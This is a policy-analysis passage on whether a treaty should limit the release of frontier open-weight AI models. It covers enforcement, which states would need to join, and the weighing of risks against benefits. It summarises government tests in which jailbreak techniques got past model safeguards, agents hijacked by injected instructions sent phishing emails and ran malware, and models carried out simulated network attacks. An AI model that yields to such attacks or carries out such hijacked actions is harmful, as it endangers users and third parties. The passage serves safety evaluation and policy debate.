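| Company liability | Pay for harm or fines if they use or offer the model | Firms with assets in party states | Disguise the model's origin |

Cloud hosts are the best place to enforce limits on a model as large as K3. There are few of them, they keep records of what they run, and they have a lot to lose if they break the rules. They would need clear instructions, because they mostly leave customers to check models themselves. CNAS found only one case in which a major American provider said publicly that it had tested a Chinese model, which was Microsoft's claim about R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated the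 models it does not sell directly.

Removing an app makes a hosted model harder to reach but doesn't restrict access to its weights. South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek's app taken off local stores for about two months in 2025, but Koreans could still use the website. Tech Policy Press reports a similar situation in China, where the authorities have approved no American models but have implicitly tolerated Chinese researchers and company experts using them through foreign proxies.

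Procurement rules are the easiest to adopt, since a government needs no new power to choose its own software, and they can spread through contractors to the wider market. Liability could cover far more private use, but only if companies know which models they are running. CNAS reports that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Zhipu's models, so a customer may be using a Chinese model without having chosen one. Governments would therefore have to require disclosure of the base model before imposing liability for using it.

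### Which states would have to join

Even combined, these measures can't keep a published model from the rest of the world, so the parties still need the publishers' governments to join. At the end of 2026, the most important of these are the United States and China. By Raschka's figures, other non-parties would be about three months behind the closed frontier if China stayed outside but the United States joined, and about six months behind if the reverse happened.

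An import ban would be an especially poor response if the United States refused to join. The strongest closed models are also American, so parties that shut out American developers would lose the access to frontier models that makes membership attractive. If China stayed out instead, parties that banned its models could at least use American ones, though at a higher price.

Once both countries had joined, the parties would have to turn to developers that matter less today. *Regulate, Don't Ban* names six Western developers of open-weight models, and only Mistral AI of France is outside the United States. France would therefore be the next state to recruit, probably together with the rest of the EU so that Mistral could not move to a neighbouring country. South Korea, which is backing five domestic developers, would follow. Adding these states would matter more than their developers' current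 rank suggests, because most of the delay comes from the last publishers to join.

Import bans could be more effective against these smaller publishers than against China. A developer in a country with a small home market needs foreign customers and probably chips that the parties control. China has a huge home market, its own chipmakers and a government willing to support its AI firms. The parties could use market access to bring in the smaller states or contain their developers, but they would still need China to join.

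China might accept a narrow limit. Cheung and Wang see Beijing moving towards a system that keeps the most sensitive models in China, and its draft export licences would give it a way to enforce such a limit. MacCarthy thinks the two governments could cooperate against cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control of AI even while they fight over chips, as they already do against online scam centres. But when their presidents met in September, they agreed only to keep talking.

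## Do the gains from limiting release outweigh the losses from ending free diffusion?

Even if every government with a leading AI developer agreed to limit releases, the limit might do more harm than good. Hospitals, researchers, small firms and poorer states use published weights, and they would lose access to the best future models. The gains probably exceed those losses only for models with a seriously dangerous ability that no published model has yet.

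### The value of waiting

A developer that keeps its weights this year can still publish them next year, but one that publishes them cannot change its mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* calls this the irreversibility dilemma. When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, waiting has a value of its own. Roughly, it pays to wait if

p × L > B,

where p is the chance that the wait reveals a serious danger, L is the harm that holding the model back would then prevent, and B is the benefit that users lose in the meantime. With invented numbers, if free use is worth $1 billion over a year and the danger would cost $50 billion, waiting a year pays when p is above 2%.

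Publishing a model's weights also makes later repairs much harder. The provider of a hosted model can fix a weakness for every customer at once, but an update to open weights protects only against misuse of copies that have it installed, and attackers will not install it. Attackers also do not need the skill to remove safeguards themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already carries thousands of model versions without safeguards.

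However, waiting helps only until someone else publishes an equally capable model, so a treaty that covered all the leading publishers could preserve the benefit for much longer than one developer could alone.

People also misuse closed models. A Lawfare article describes an attacker with little apparent expertise who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and met very little resistance. It adds that a locally run Qwen model could now do the same work, and that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model. A limit on new releases comes too late to prevent that kind of crime.

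### What the government tests found

The main public evidence on the safeguards of Chinese open-weight models comes from CAISI, the US government's testing centre. It published five reports on such models between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Just Security.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

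These results are stronger evidence about DeepSeek than about open weights, because the American models in the evaluation included gpt-oss, which anyone can also download. The announcement was also political, with the Commerce Secretary declaring that American AI "dominates".

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed findings, which makes it easier to trust. CAISI gave the model 30 clearly malicious requests, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 publicly known methods of bypassing safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both times. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that asked for working software attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than American ones.

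Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks either. In the simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 has since completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm has recorded for an openly available model.

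CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in safeguards in place during its tests. It describes the results as a lower bound on misuse, because someone who runs the model privately can remove those safeguards. A high refusal rate is therefore evidence that a casual user will have some trouble misusing a model, but little evidence that a determined user will. For a release limit, a model's capabilities matter much more than its refusals.

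### Harm so far

The clearest documented harm comes from small models. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of its 2024 report, notes that people use open-weight models with well under 10 billion weights to make child sexual abuse images and nonconsensual intimate images. A treaty on frontier models would not cover models this small.

Evidence about more advanced models is thinner. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an attacker in China who used DeepSeek to choose targets and attack them automatically. The attacker tried to break into more than 460 systems in all. The automated attacks failed, and the confirmed damage, including data stolen from three organisations, came from manual work. The attacker used DeepSeek through the company's own hosted service, so the company could have closed the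 account, as OpenAI did with an account it linked to the campaign. The case is therefore evidence of a lax host and provides little evidence about published weights.

Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 found Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks. TeamT5 could not always tell which model the groups used, and attacks may have risen for other reasons. A release limit would also do little against these groups, because a Chinese developer could give them its weights privately. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's safeguards, which shows interest in misusing the model but does not measure any harm.

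Nobody has yet shown that open-weight frontier models have added much to real harm, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still calls the extra risk unclear. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers might have seen little of the added harm even if it were considerably larger. Someone who misuses a private copy has no account for a provider to flag, and Unit 42 learned of one attacker's methods only because the AI agent accidentally put the attacker's files online.

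### What users would lose

A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep patient records in the building and use the model without an internet connection. AISI adds that the provider of open weights can't change or withdraw the model once people depend on it. This protects users from a shutdown like the one in June 2026, though it also stops the developer from repairing a dangerous model.

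Limiting release would also make independent testing harder. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. When it tested Kimi K3 before the weights were public, it could run only some of its cyber tests because of the hosting arrangements. Some safety research also requires access to a model's internals, and AISI has a team that does this work on open weights. A sandbox could preserve much of this research, but its operator would decide who could use it.

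Competition is another benefit. Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so its developer can't easily raise the price. AISI's prices suggest how large this benefit may be. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. Openness doesn't explain the whole difference, since companies can also sell closed models cheaply.

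Poorer states have the fewest alternatives. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, an organisation often has to choose between a small downloaded model and a service that sends its data abroad.

Supporters of a limit can fairly reply that most of these benefits come from models the limit would not cover. A clinic, for example, can summarize patient notes with a model that cannot hack into a bank. The limit would mainly hurt users who need frontier ability but cannot rely on a foreign host, such as a ministry that works with classified data. It would also indirectly hurt users of small models, because developers use large published models to improve smaller ones, as DeepSeek did with R1.

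### Marginal risk

Marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what is already possible, is hard to measure. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets it out in six steps. The assessor specifies an attack, then asks how likely it is without open models and how well existing defences work. The assessor next shows how much risk the release adds and how hard that added risk would be to defend against, then states the assumptions and uncertainties. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier research and found too little evidence to judge the marginal risk of many kinds of misuse.

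*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it. The researchers trained the model further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cyber security, assuming an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. The altered model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 overall. It was slightly ahead of existing open-weight models in biology, and the extra training barely improved its cyber skills.

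The estimated risk of releasing gpt-oss depends heavily on what it is compared with. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what a persistent attacker might extract. Real o3 customers faced refusals and monitoring, so releasing gpt-oss may have added more risk than that comparison suggests. But the rival open-weight models did not get the same extra training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them.

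Wallace and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can compound. If each release raised expected harm by 10%, ten releases would multiply it by about 2.6, even though no single release looked alarming.

The test has another flaw when applied to a treaty. Suppose five firms are each about to publish an equally capable model, and the first to appear will cause $1 billion of harm a year. Each firm can truthfully say that its own release adds almost nothing if the others go ahead, but together the five releases cause the whole $1 billion. Parties should therefore compare a release with what outsiders would have if every party complied, including models published outside the treaty.

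The right decision thus depends on both the model's abilities and what others have released:

| What the model can do | An equal model is already public | Nobody has published an equal one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, such as translation | Publish | Publish |
| Attack software much better than earlier models | Holding back gains little | Hold back while software makers fix flaws, then publish |
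| Help a novice make a biological weapon | Holding back gains little, so strengthen other defences | Keep the weights closed |

Limiting the release of a new model still has some benefit when a model with the same skills has already been released, because the new one may be cheaper to run or easier to adapt, and so reach more people. Other defences, such as having companies that make DNA check their orders, are worth having in any case, since a treaty may fail.

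### Would restriction make AI less safe?

Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting models may weaken the safety it is meant to protect. Most states cannot train a frontier model, so open weights are one of the few ways they can get AI that they control. If governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, people will turn to unapproved tools, foreign clouds and suppliers beyond the reach of Western regulation, and their activity will be harder to see.

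The first step is sound, at least for the near future, but the evidence for the next is weak. Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69% of 302 cyber security leaders suspected or knew that their staff were using banned public AI tools. But the smugglers were moving chips that already existed, whereas a user can't smuggle weights that no developer has published or leaked. The survey shows that people ignore bans on what is easy to get, since the staff were using services that anyone could reach.

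The claim that limiting release reduces visibility into how people use models is the weakest. A developer already can't see what someone does with a downloaded model run at home. If a limit pushes that person to a foreign hosted service, the foreign provider can at least see the requests. Visibility falls only when a restriction drives people away from monitored services, and a ban on publishing weights would usually push people toward them.

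Like MacCarthy, Gomes notes that further training can weaken a closed model's safeguards too, but the provider of a closed model can cut the customer off. Gomes also compares weights to the encryption software that the United States failed to contain in the 1990s. The comparison fits weights that are already public, but it fits unpublished ones less well because a competent programmer could write encryption software from a published method, while training a frontier model takes thousands of chips.

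Gomes would instead build controls into AI chips so that authorities could verify how people use them. Gomes acknowledges that these controls would take years to spread because existing chips would stay in service, and accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks in extreme cases and that subsidised, monitored cloud access would keep more users under observation. The argument is therefore a good reason to offer outsiders something when a treaty withholds weights, but not to publish every model.

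### Monitoring in 2024 and now

In 2024 the US government chose to monitor open-weight models, after the NTIA weighed restricting, monitoring or actively promoting them. The agency worried that restrictions would slow safety research and drive talent abroad, and that the risks would remain if other countries kept publishing. Monitoring would give officials time to gather evidence and build expertise.

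That decision was reasonable on the evidence of 2024, but models have clearly become better at attacking networks since then. In August 2025, every model that Wallace and colleagues tested in simulated networks, including o3, failed unless it received hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a whole network attack once in ten tries. The networks were different, so the comparison is rough.

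The government's ability to monitor has grown too. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* reports that officials have asked companies about hosting open-weight models for these tests. But monitoring can prevent a release only if someone acts on the results before the weights are published. AISI and CAISI published their findings on K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before its weights were due, but had no power to delay the release.

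The NTIA's objection about other countries applied to the United States acting alone, so a treaty that included China would address much of it. The objection about research would remain, though the NTIA expected narrow restrictions to do less harm than broad ones.

### Middle courses

A developer can offer hosted access first and publish the weights later. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends publishing only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period. People who depend on open weights eventually get the model, but months after their competitors with hosted access. However, a year of hosted use without substantial harm shows only that the model is fairly safe with its safeguards on. Before publishing, the developer would also have to study what customers tried and failed to do, and test the model without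 safeguards.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the Beijing group Concordia AI, selected security partners tested the model first, other users then got hosted access, and the weights came last. The framework would suspend the release of any model that crosses a "red line", and it sets a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. These rules are sensible, but the developer still decides whether its own model has crossed the line. GLM-5.3 came out with the attack skills that Irregular and Epoch AI measured, so the staged release gave some defenders a head start but delayed wider access to those skills only briefly.

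Another option is to publish a model that has learned less about dangerous subjects. Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, so its failure rate doubled. The company says the model kept its general coding skills. It is therefore somewhat less useful to attackers and nearly as useful to ordinary programmers.

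But K3.1 Pro beat its predecessor on the test, so the best cyber skills available in published weights improved. Moonshot AI says it aims not to release weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability. Closed models set that frontier, so this aim would still allow the release of open-weight models almost as capable as the best closed ones. A treaty would instead need a fixed limit on dangerous skills.

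Finally, parties could offer non-parties hosted access without the weights. People in countries with few chips would gain most, since they could use a model too large for any machine they own. Providers would gain customers and could watch for misuse. Governments that need secrecy and local firms that want to adapt a model's weights would lose. Users could also lose access if the service were shut down. The attacks run through DeepSeek's service show that the safety gain depends on the host, so parties would have to set minimum standards for monitoring.

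Giving non-parties generous access to hosted models would weaken their reason to join the treaty. In the earlier invented example, joining is worth 60 to a state, so it would stay out if it could get hosted access worth 65 without joining. An older hosted model worth 50 would still be useful to its schools and hospitals, but the state would gain more by joining.
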